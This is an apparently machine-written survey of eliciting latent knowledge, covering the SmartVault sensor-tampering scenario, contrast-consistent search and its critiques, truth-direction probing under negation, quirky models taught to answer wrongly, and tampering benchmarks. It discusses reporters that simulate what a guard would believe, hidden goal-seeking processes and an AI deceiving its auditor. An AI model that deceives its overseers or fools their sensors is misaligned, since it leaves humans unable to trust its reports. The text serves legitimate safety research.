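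The probabilities of a statement and its opposite must add up to 1, so we can detect the shift on questions that inspectors leave open. An inspector would accept neither "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" nor "The number of stars in the Milky Way is odd", so both would get a probability near 0. But an inspector who sees the perfectly fitted photograph accepts "Nobody touched the camera" and rejects its opposite, so the shifted answers also add up to 1 and the check doesn't detect the shift in the case that matters.

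A better minimal pair for this case is "Nobody touched the camera" and "A careful inspector would conclude that nobody touched the camera". If the predictor never gave the two sentences different answers, even for plans designed to fool inspectors, the testers would have reason to suspect a shift without knowing the right answers.

### Cheap model-theoretic truth

The problem is more fundamental for a reporter trained to translate a predictor's internal states. Logicians call a sentence true in a model if it is true under a given specification of what its words refer to. A sentence can easily be true in this sense, because there are usually many ways to specify what its words refer to.

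If ten yes-or-no features describe the predictor's state, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. A reading of "The diamond is in the room" assigns "true" or "false" to each state. If people label 100 runs, each with a different internal state, 924 states remain unlabeled, so 2⁹²⁴ readings agree with all 100 labels. A reporter could translate faithfully according to any of these readings.

More labels and a preference for simplicity would rule out most of these readings, since nearly all of them are arbitrary lists. But these measures might not rule out the reading "a guard would believe that the diamond is in the room", which may be simple and is true in every run that people label correctly.

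Requiring consistent answers does not solve this either. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, and logicians can build one out of the natural numbers. A reporter could similarly work out what a person would say, then pick an interpretation of the predictor's activations that makes those words true. Its answers would be true under that interpretation, but the guard would learn nothing about the diamond from them.

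The Scientist AI has no separate reporter. Its factual records include measurements, which rule out many interpretations that consistency alone would allow, but only where someone has taken a measurement.

### When nothing in the model matches the question

It may be unclear what an honest answer is even if we can see the predictor's internal computation perfectly. Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty assumes that the predictor has a variable for whatever the question is about. A predictor that represents only constantly changing physical fields has no variable for a chair or a diamond.

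Christiano and colleagues handle such cases by asking why things look as they do. Suppose someone asks the field-based predictor whether a chair is the same one they sat on a minute ago. It should answer yes if the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. If a person swapped the chair for a carefully chosen double, "nothing happened to it" is false, whatever concepts the predictor uses. It is also false if the person replaced the chair piece by piece, even though philosophers might dispute whether the result is the "same" chair. Similarly, the guard needs to know whether the diamond looks like yesterday's because it stayed where it was or because somebody made a good copy.

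This rule gives less guidance when the human concept is itself mistaken. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, people think that a bad vapor called miasma causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, they would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because the pattern people describe with that word has a real cause. If someone poisoned the guests, the AI should say that miasma was not the cause. Christiano and colleagues would never accept miasma as a counterexample to a training method, because the concept is too poor to support unambiguous statements. The diamond is a much better case, but a guarantee over sentences is still only as definite as the concepts they use.

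### What would count as a belief

To check the answers against the network's own beliefs, a researcher needs to know what a belief inside a network would look like. Researchers can measure people's beliefs by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can read and alter every number inside it, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false. They set four standards for treating such a state as a belief.

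- Accuracy: on subjects where the model should know the answers, the state should usually mark truths as true.
- Coherence: the marks should roughly obey logic and probability, survive rewording, and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and job candidates alike.
- Use: the model should rely on the state in producing its output.

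Each standard is a matter of degree, and a state can meet one of them without being a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes by Azaria and Mitchell that scored well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on other negations. Researchers can add negations to a dataset, but they have to label the sentences themselves, so they can't as easily separate truth from "true and easy to verify online". Coherence has a similar weakness, since a state that tracks whether most Westerners believe a sentence can also be fairly consistent.

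Uniformity would help most with ELK, because it would let researchers extend a method from questions they can check to questions they can't. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by altering that state and seeing what changes. If they change a model's representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" from "true" to "false", it might start to recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella in the rain. But nobody has a good overall account of how language models use their beliefs, and accurate beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one.

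In the vault, a state that stands for "a guard would believe this" could meet the first three standards on everything people can label. The predictor would also use this state to predict what guards do, so the experiment would have to show how the state is used, not just that it is used. In a run with an untouched camera, altering the state for the diamond's presence should change the predicted footage, while altering the state for the guard's belief should change only the guard's predicted behavior. This result would be good evidence of how the predictor uses each state in ordinary runs, but it might use the same state differently in a run that no one understands.

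Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may contain no state that meets their standards. A model might instead track the truth by different means for different subjects. Failing to find a single truth marker would therefore not show that the model is ignorant.

Besides finding the right proposition, a guard also has to know how the system is using it. Chalmers stresses that a system can hold the same proposition as a belief, a goal or a supposition, and that these lead to very different actions. The vault's predictor evaluates many plans that the vault will never carry out, so an internal state for "A photograph covers the lens" may describe only what would happen under one of them. The guard therefore has to know which plan the state belongs to.

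Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as the long-term aim. A thought log would be a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes, such as a goal to win a chess game and an 80% credence that a certain move will win it. On most theories Chalmers reviews, what an internal state represents depends on the information it carries about the world, how the system uses it, or both. On many, it also depends on the system's surroundings, so a predictor that had learned only from a simulated vault might have beliefs about simulated diamonds. Chalmers thinks that replacing "water" with a description like "the clear liquid around here" would preserve most of what interpreters need. Current methods are far from producing such a log. A standard probe covers one proposition at a time, and a model's written reasoning can misstate or omit what led to its answer.

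### Whether plain answers are enough

Christiano and colleagues argue that people may not need the rest of the log. They sketch how a powerful AI could act on long-term human interests while answering only plain questions.

1. A person compares possible versions of themselves a day from now, asking the AI what happened to each. One was fed and another missed a meal, so the person prefers to hand decisions to the first.
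2. The AI predicts whom that future person would choose in turn, and repeats this many times.
3. The AI picks the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

Each person judges only nearby events, but later people may have learned enough to judge matters that the first person could not understand. The AI has to keep people safe, gather resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for them to decide, so it doesn't have to predict their opinions in detail.

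The plan assumes that keeping people safe is fairly easy even while the AI pursues complex plans, and that people will be content if at first it does little besides keep them safe. Small mistakes could also add up along the chain. Christiano and colleagues answer that people already run this risk, because their choices today shape who makes their choices tomorrow.

Manipulation is harder to deal with. It might take an AI less effort to make future people easy to please than to serve them well, so someone outside a given future would have to evaluate it. To guard against influence that nobody can recognize, Christiano and colleagues would compare the same person's conclusions in different futures, as in the paperclip advertisement example. They also describe how this comparison could go wrong. Suppose most mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad without any obvious symptom. The normal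 mixture would then look like the exception, and the comparison would count madness as the proper result of reflection. The AI would need a further rule that favors the conditions people are adapted to.

If the scheme works, beliefs that no sentence expresses are much less worrying, because people can leave unfamiliar concepts to their successors. But the scheme would still fail at the first step if the meaning of a key sentence had shifted. For example, if "this person is unharmed" has come to mean "this person would look unharmed", the first successor may be someone who only looks unharmed.

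### Hidden goals and coordinated errors

Bengio and colleagues offer a different reason why safety may not require a full solution to ELK. They consider a predictor whose weights contain a hidden process that pursues its own goal. If the Explainer's statements reveal that process, auditors can read about it. If the statements look innocent, their probabilities still have to support the final answer, and training penalizes a chain of reasoning that does not support its conclusion. To cause great harm undetected, the process would have to produce many wrong safety estimates that are consistent with each other.

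They turn this into a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They take a harm chosen by the designers and compare its probability p in the vault (or any other system) when the predictor is used behind its guardrail and when the predictor never answers. The predictor is dangerous if using it raises the log-odds of the harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by more than a set limit. For example, raising p from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70 to the log-odds. These probabilities come from the posterior, so a danger that the data do not reveal does not count.

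Next they sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far each is from the posterior. The bound has two factors:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad limits how many times larger training can make the share within a band. Whatever band the trained predictor falls in, its chance of being dangerous is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average over all bands. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

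The theorem does not show that either factor is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot could gradually cause severe mental harm to 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly passed 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration, since the theorem does not assume independence.

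The independence assumption is the weak point, because one mistaken concept can cause all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in a thousand took "harmful" to mean "visibly harmful", and that was enough to pass every reply, the share would be at least one in a thousand however many replies there were. Bengio and colleagues recognize that a systematic shift in meaning could be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare. A more detailed version of their bound replaces independence with a geometric assumption, but harmful errors may still not be rare if they lie along directions in which predictors can vary widely with little effect on the loss.

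The coordination argument also does little to protect the diamond. A single false prediction that nobody will tamper with the camera may be enough to lose it, and the vault's search tends to find the plans for which the predictor makes that error.

The argument for a small C_bad is that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so nothing steers it toward harm. But training can favor a dangerous predictor for other reasons. For example, a predictor that takes factual sentences to mean what informed people accept might predict what people write very well. If R_shell were 10⁻¹² and one in a hundred trained predictors in some band were dangerous, C_bad would have to be at least 10¹⁰. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, and once C_bad × R_shell reaches 1, the bound rules nothing out.

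Nobody can compute either factor directly for a realistic network. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors from different random starts and looking for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

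## Experiments with probes trained on consistency alone

The first experiments on real language models used consistency in a much simpler way than the Scientist AI does. In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to identify a model's knowledge without using labels, which may contain human mistakes, or the model's answers, which may be false. They noted that ELK is usually posed as a worst-case problem, but they treated it as a problem where experiments with current models could make progress. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe using little more than the rule that "yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to a clear question.

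### Scoring a contrast pair

1. Researchers turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. They run the model on both versions and record its activations at the end of each.
3. They average the activations of all the "Yes" versions and subtract this average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" versions. Without this step, the most obvious difference within a pair would be the final word.
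4. A linear probe scores each version. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimize the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs.

If p⁺ is the score of the "Yes" version and p⁻ is the score of the "No" version, the losses are

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by scoring everything 0.5, so the confidence loss penalizes any pair in which neither score is close to 0.

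Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" version 0.9 and the "No" version 0.2. This gives two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes, 0.9 from the first version and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 from the second. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. CCS averages the two estimates to get an answer score of 0.85 and answers "yes" because the score is above 0.5.

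The losses don't determine which end of the scale means "true". If the probe swapped the two scores, the losses would stay the same but the answer would flip. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate on the test set, so their evaluation used labels, but only for this choice. They suggest that conjunctions could settle it without labels, because "A and B" can't be true more often than "A".

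### The first results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They compared CCS with each model's more probable answer, after adjusting the threshold so that these answers split evenly between the two options. They also trained a probe on labels to estimate the best accuracy a linear probe could reach.

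| Model | Model's own answers | CCS | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

Across five models, CCS beat the models' own answers by an average of four points, but well over half of that gain came from T5. The average leaves out a sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The probe trained on labels scored 12.5 points higher than CCS, so the activations held a good deal of information that CCS missed.

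Another experiment came closer to ELK. Burns and colleagues began each prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, hoping that the model would imitate the mistakes even if it internally represented the correct answer. This didn't affect most of the models, but UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. UnifiedQA behaved much the same after a series of *correctly* answered questions, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. CCS also held up only on activations from the encoder, which processes the input. Its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on activations from the decoder, which produces the answer. Burns and colleagues did not test models that were actively lying, and they acknowledge that CCS can work only if the model is evaluating whether the input is true.

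"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tests a simpler method with no consistency loss. For each pair, the method subtracts the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation. It then finds the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. Classifying the answers by their position along this direction gave an average accuracy of 70.1%, barely below that of CCS.

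### Alice's opinion has the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the two losses do not single out truth. A rule such as "Alice would say yes" assigns "yes" or "no" to every question. For any such rule, a probe can score the version with the rule's answer 1 and the other version 0. The scores then add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both losses are zero, whether or not Alice is right.

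A second theorem covers real probes, which give scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a probe that tracks the truth gives the scores 0.9 and 0.2, as before. If Alice would also say yes, a probe that tracks her opinion can give the same scores. If she would say no, it can give 1 minus each score.

| | Probe that tracks the truth | Probe that tracks Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the "Yes" version | 0.9 | 0.1 |
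| Score of the "No" version | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Consistency loss | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Confidence loss | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Confidence loss, corrected | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Answer score | 0.85 | 0.15 |

With the original confidence loss, the probe that tracks Alice does slightly better here, because that loss rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by treating both extremes alike, which makes the losses equal. They proved that the same replacement works for any probe and any rule. Replacing the scores only on questions where the probe and the rule disagree makes the probe follow the rule without changing its loss.

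The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions. A linear probe can follow Alice's opinion only if the model's activations represent it in a suitable form, and even then training might find a probe that follows the truth instead. Farquhar and colleagues also make this point, and they run experiments to see what training finds.

### Bananas, sheds and opinions

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues took prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. They then trained 50 CCS probes, each from a different random start, on the activations of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes instead separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts perfectly.

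The consistency loss penalizes a probe that responds only to "Banana", because both versions of a pair end in the same random word and would get the same score. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for how a probe can still pick up the random word. The model may have a direction for combinations of features, with "positive" and "Banana" or "negative" and "Shed" at one end, and the other two combinations at the opposite end. Changing the answer then moves a statement from one end to the other, as a change of truth value would. Subtracting the averages does not remove this direction because each average mixes banana prompts with shed prompts.

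Real datasets are unlikely to contain such a distraction, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her view of each one, which the researchers had picked at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's view and ignored the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only have detected whether the prompt used the same word for Alice's view and for the proposed answer, so the result does not prove that the probes had found a representation of what Alice believes.

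In a third experiment, the model had to infer Alice's view. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and the prompt contained worked examples in which Alice answered wrongly whenever the correct topic was "company", because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while still doing well on other topics. Of the experiments, this one most resembles the human simulator, because the prompt did not state her answer. But simpler methods that don't use consistency mostly gave the correct topic, and every method remained highly accurate on a version of T5 trained to follow instructions.

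### Why prominent features win

In a post about the method's place in wider alignment work, Burns (2022) gave a reason for optimism that holds even if the losses do not single out truth. Burns expected truth to be one of only a few truth-like features in a model, so researchers could list the candidates and would need only a little more information to choose the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs would be another truth-like feature that a probe could find.

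Measurements in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) suggest that the CCS losses narrow the choice of probe less than the first results implied. Roger tested two models on datasets where a probe trained on labels was at least 90% accurate. CCS did find a single probe that worked across datasets. But probes with random weights averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets, so an accuracy well above 50% may have little to do with training. On most of the datasets, Roger also found more than 20 orthogonal probes that were about as accurate as the CCS probe.

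Twenty such probes may not represent twenty different concepts. If a network stores the same fact in many places with a little noise, a separate accurate probe can be trained on each copy. The finding shows that CCS does not identify a unique direction, but it doesn't show whether the other directions would disagree with the one CCS finds on questions that people can't check.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes with only one of the CCS losses at a time to see what each contributes. On five datasets where CCS worked well with Llama-2-7B, average accuracies were between 60% and 70% with the consistency loss alone, compared with 81% to 100% with the confidence loss alone.

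A probe can be consistent simply because the activations hardly vary along its direction, so that every statement scores close to 0.5 and every pair adds up to about 1. The confidence loss steers the probe away from such directions and toward those with the most variation. The direction with the most variation is often the right one when a dataset consists of clean pairs that differ mainly in truth, but not when words like "banana" and "shed" have been added to the statements. In practice, much of the success of CCS depended on how carefully people had built the pairs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey, similarly lists CCS among the techniques that still need datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

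### Attempts to repair the method

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractions before training the probe. They averaged the two activations in each pair, which should cancel the difference between a true statement and its false counterpart, and grouped pairs with similar averages. In the first experiment, this tends to separate the banana prompts from the shed prompts. They then subtracted the averages within each group, where the random word no longer varies.

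With the random words, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for a probe trained on labels. With Alice's stated opinion, it raised accuracy from 56% to 77%. Laurito and colleagues also found that her opinion distracted the probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Ordinary CCS remained accurate on three other models when they repeated the experiment in which Alice avoids the answer "company".

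The repair relies on the distraction being unrelated to the truth, as it was when the experimenters assigned Alice's opinions at random. In the SmartVault, what a guard would believe is nearly always true. If the method grouped together all the runs where the footage looks safe, "The diamond is in the room" would be true in almost all of them. Subtracting the group's average would then remove most of the difference between true and false along with the guard's opinion. The few runs with a perfectly fitted photograph would still differ from the rest, but they would contribute so little variation that a probe might easily miss them.

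Laurito and colleagues state that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from the knowledge of a character it simulates. They showed this with a dataset of common misconceptions, on which ordinary CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate with one that presented the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith. Their method changed neither figure by more than a percentage point. A probe trained on labels reached 81% with both prompts. A linear probe could therefore find the information with either prompt, but the wording affected how easily a method without labels could find it.

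EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found that CCS results could vary widely between runs, datasets and models. Its own method, VINC-S, also requires paraphrases to get similar scores, and it can use labels where they exist.

Schouten and Bloem replace the search with a direct calculation. They look for directions along which the sum of a pair's two activations is small relative to how much the activations vary overall. This is an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation that here produces a ranked list of directions with a number for each. If the first number is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably differ in only one respect.

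The list explained why CCS did little better than chance on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. Schouten and Bloem examined the examples at the two ends of the first direction and found that it separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. After "A man cut in front of me in the long line", for instance, "I confronted him" was at one end and "I smiled at him" was at the other. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS probes.

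A ranked list lets people inspect the directions that could be mistaken for truth, instead of hoping that training avoids them. Inspection worked on COPA because pleasant endings are easy to tell apart from plausible ones. A direction that tracks what guards believe would be harder to catch, because its examples would look true to the guards inspecting them.

### Does a truth direction survive negation?

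CCS trains a probe to distinguish "Yes" from "No" after the same question, but this does not guarantee that the probe handles the word "not" inside a sentence. A probe could satisfy both CCS losses on every pair and still classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

Most early tests of negation used probes trained on labels, including the ones that Levinstein and Herrmann found failed on negated sentences. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann also found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and concluded that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has identified truth.

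Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that probes failed on negated sentences because of the models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The kind of probe made little difference with the more capable models. Stronger models may therefore represent truth in a way that depends less on a sentence's form. However, the bar for success was low, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted.

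Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that a probe's results also depend on which layer it reads. They trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on sentences of the same kind. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way handled both kinds of sentence.

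To explain this, Poulis and colleagues measured two directions that earlier researchers had identified. One separates true from false whether or not the sentence contains "not". The other reverses when "not" appears, so it is closer to tracking whether the city and country in the sentence belong together. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. Their shares are equal at around layer 12, and after that the general direction dominates. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at about this depth, so their mixed results may partly reflect the choice of layer.

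Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied a negation test to CCS, using pairs of harmful and harmless statements and 16 models. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse for models whose activations had separated the two kinds of statement well, as one would expect if their probes had been responding to the negation. Scores for the other models did not worsen in this way, which suggests that their probes had not been tracking the meaning of "not".

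### Conjunction, counting and new tasks

Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on single facts also worked fairly well on sentences that joined two facts with "and", and somewhat less well on sentences that joined them with "or". They then used a probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with about 55% of all the answers.

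Shared wording does not explain all of this transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with a classifier that sees only the words of a sentence. After training on sentences about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, the word classifier had an accuracy of 0.49 on Spanish translations, no better than guessing, while the probes scored 0.97. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the probes scored 0.07 for a model with 13 billion parameters and 0.55 for one with 70 billion. The word classifier scored 0.00 on this test, presumably because the wording that indicates a true sentence in one set indicates a false one in the other. The larger model's 0.55 is therefore an improvement on wording alone, but it is still too low to be of use in telling which number is smaller.

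Transfer is worse when the model has to keep track of intermediate results. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82 on them, so the activations did contain the information, but in a different direction. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues did not check what the model would have answered for these sums, so it may not have known the answers.

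Even a harmless change to the prompt can shift the best probe's direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual sentence, the best probe's direction was almost at right angles to the one for the sentence alone. Their models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the direction may be more stable in larger models. Poulis and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues, who found that probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred better than those trained on one.

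For ELK, this means a probe's record on simple questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on a complicated one. The claim that a plan involves no tampering may depend on many more intermediate steps than the count of cities does. Researchers can notice the failure with cities because they know where the cities are.

### Which features the negation rule excludes

Suppose a guard uses a CCS probe on the vault's predictor to check whether anyone tampered with the camera, in a run where a photograph fits perfectly over the lens. The probe might have learned any of several features.

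| What the probe responds to | Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the text ends in "No" | Low | High | Subtracting the averages |
| Whether the text is about a camera | High | High | The consistency loss |
| Nothing that varies between statements | 0.5 | 0.5 | The confidence loss |
| What the predictor has worked out | High | Low | Nothing |
| What a guard would believe | Low | High | Nothing |

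The method excludes many features, because most of what a network represents about a sentence stays the same when "Yes" becomes "No". It doesn't exclude the guard's opinion, because a guard who accepts one answer rejects the other. Adding rules for conjunctions or paraphrases would exclude more features, but not this one. Farquhar and colleagues expect any later method based on the consistency of knowledge to have the same problem, because a model can simulate people whose beliefs are consistent. Bao and colleagues suspect that even probes trained on labels detect what is both true and widely accepted.

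To separate the last two rows, researchers need runs in which they know the model has the right answer and the guard has the wrong one. Such runs are hard to find in a model that someone else trained, but researchers can create them by training a model to give wrong answers under conditions they choose.

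## Experiments with labeled probes on models taught to answer wrongly

When a model answers correctly, a probe that detects its knowledge scores the same as one that predicts its answer. Testing which of these a probe does therefore requires cases where the model's answer contradicts its knowledge, along with evidence of that knowledge that is independent of the probe.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues produced such cases by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. Their "quirky" models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic error when it contains the name Bob. In Bob's case, the models label a sum as true if its first digit is one too high, as in 25 + 13 = 48, and place a city in the northern hemisphere if it is in the eastern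 one. Mallen and colleagues wrote 12 datasets and fine-tuned eight models on each, producing 96 quirky models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

Their main experiment puts the researcher in the position of a developer who can check only easy questions.

1. Sort the questions by difficulty, and call the easiest quarter easy and the hardest quarter hard. For sums, difficulty depends on the size of the smaller number.
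2. Train a linear probe on the model's activations for Alice's easy questions, using the correct answers as labels.
3. Apply the probe to Bob's hard questions, where the model has learned to give Bob's wrong answers.

In Alice's examples, the correct answer is also the model's next word, so a probe trained on them could learn to predict either one. A probe that learned to predict the next word would reproduce Bob's errors.

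Mallen and colleagues score a probe by how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behavior it recovers:

gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's own answers, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Both read the final layer. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method, a labeled probe on contrast pairs, reached 0.79:

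(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.26 / 0.34 ≈ 0.76

The published figure is 75%, and the difference comes from rounding. When the questions were not also harder, the probe recovered 89%. Results varied by subject, from 92% on hemispheres to 40% on science questions. Probes trained without labels recovered 54%.

Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob, perhaps because later layers prepare the output. A developer has to choose a layer without seeing any of Bob's questions, so Mallen and colleagues propose a rule that uses only the kind of data the probe trained on. The developer picks the earliest layer whose AUROC is at least 95% of the way from 0.5 to the best layer's AUROC. If the best layer reaches 0.90, that is the first layer with 0.88 or more.

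These results count against the fear that a probe trained on easy questions will always learn to predict the model's output. But the fine-tuning may have made the truth unusually easy to find, because it trained the models to answer correctly whenever Alice's name appeared. It also adjusted only a small set of added weights. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. Longer or heavier training might make the truth even harder to find.

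### A diamond in a Python list

The experiments closest to the SmartVault do not teach the model the truth. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses short Python programs in which the vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. Three sensors then check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

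Some programs fool all three sensors. One overwrites the shine reading and the printed description, then adds a rock as hard as a diamond. The robber then removes the diamond, and every reading stays positive.

The programs are either trusted or untrusted. Trusted programs use only simple actions that never fool the sensors, so their readings are always right. Untrusted programs may also use more elaborate actions, and the developer sees their readings but doesn't know which are false. Roger and colleagues first train a language model to predict the readings, including the false ones, as the SmartVault's predictor learns to predict footage. They then look for a probe on that model that separates programs where the diamond is there from programs where the sensors falsely indicate that it is.

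A probe trained on the trusted set could learn either "the diamond is there" or "all three sensors will be positive", because both are true of the same trusted programs. Roger and colleagues try several methods to avoid this ambiguity.

- **Learning from botched tampering.** If a program fakes the shine but not the hardness, the sensors disagree, and the developer can see that something is wrong without knowing where the diamond is. A probe trained to separate such programs from trusted ones may learn signs of tampering that are also present when the tampering succeeds.
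- **Erasing the sensors' verdict.** The developer finds the direction in the activations that separates positive readings from the rest and removes it. A probe trained on what is left of the trusted data can no longer rely on that direction, and may pick up the diamond instead.
- **Looking for unfamiliar positives.** A probe learns to distinguish trusted from untrusted programs with positive readings, in the hope that successful tampering looks stranger than a real diamond in an untrusted program.

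These methods all beat simple baselines on the vault programs. Roger and colleagues also built a dataset of stories about an AI with a profit target. In some, the AI plans to deceive its auditor. The probe for botched tampering did best of these methods on the stories, but much worse than a probe trained on the true answers. On a dataset of functions that pass their tests but may still be wrong, none of the methods beat the simplest baselines, possibly because this dataset contains no failed attempts that leave strong evidence of tampering.

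Roger and colleagues argue that detecting tampering may be easier than eliciting arbitrary knowledge because tampering attempts sometimes fail. This would not help the vault's guard if the AI system fooled all its sensors whenever it tried, since there would be no failed attempts to learn from. The Python programs also came from random combinations of actions, so nothing selected them to evade the probe, whereas the vault's search might select actions that do.

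### Flagging an unusual answer

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags answers that the model produced in an unusual way and leaves people to find out why, so it needs no translation. ARC proposed using explanations to define "unusual", but the experiments so far use statistics.

Mallen and colleagues ran their probes at every layer and collected the scores for each question in a list. From Alice's easy questions they learned the average list and how the scores in it vary together. They then measured how far a new list lay from the average:

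distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new list, μ is the average and Σ is the table of how the scores vary together. The table matters because a combination of scores can be rare even when each score is ordinary by itself. As an invented example, suppose scores from a middle layer and a late layer both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. If both scores are 1, the distance is about 1.0. If the first is 1 and the second is −1, the distance is about 4.5. A model might produce the second combination if its middle layers represented the truth and its late layers prepared a denial.

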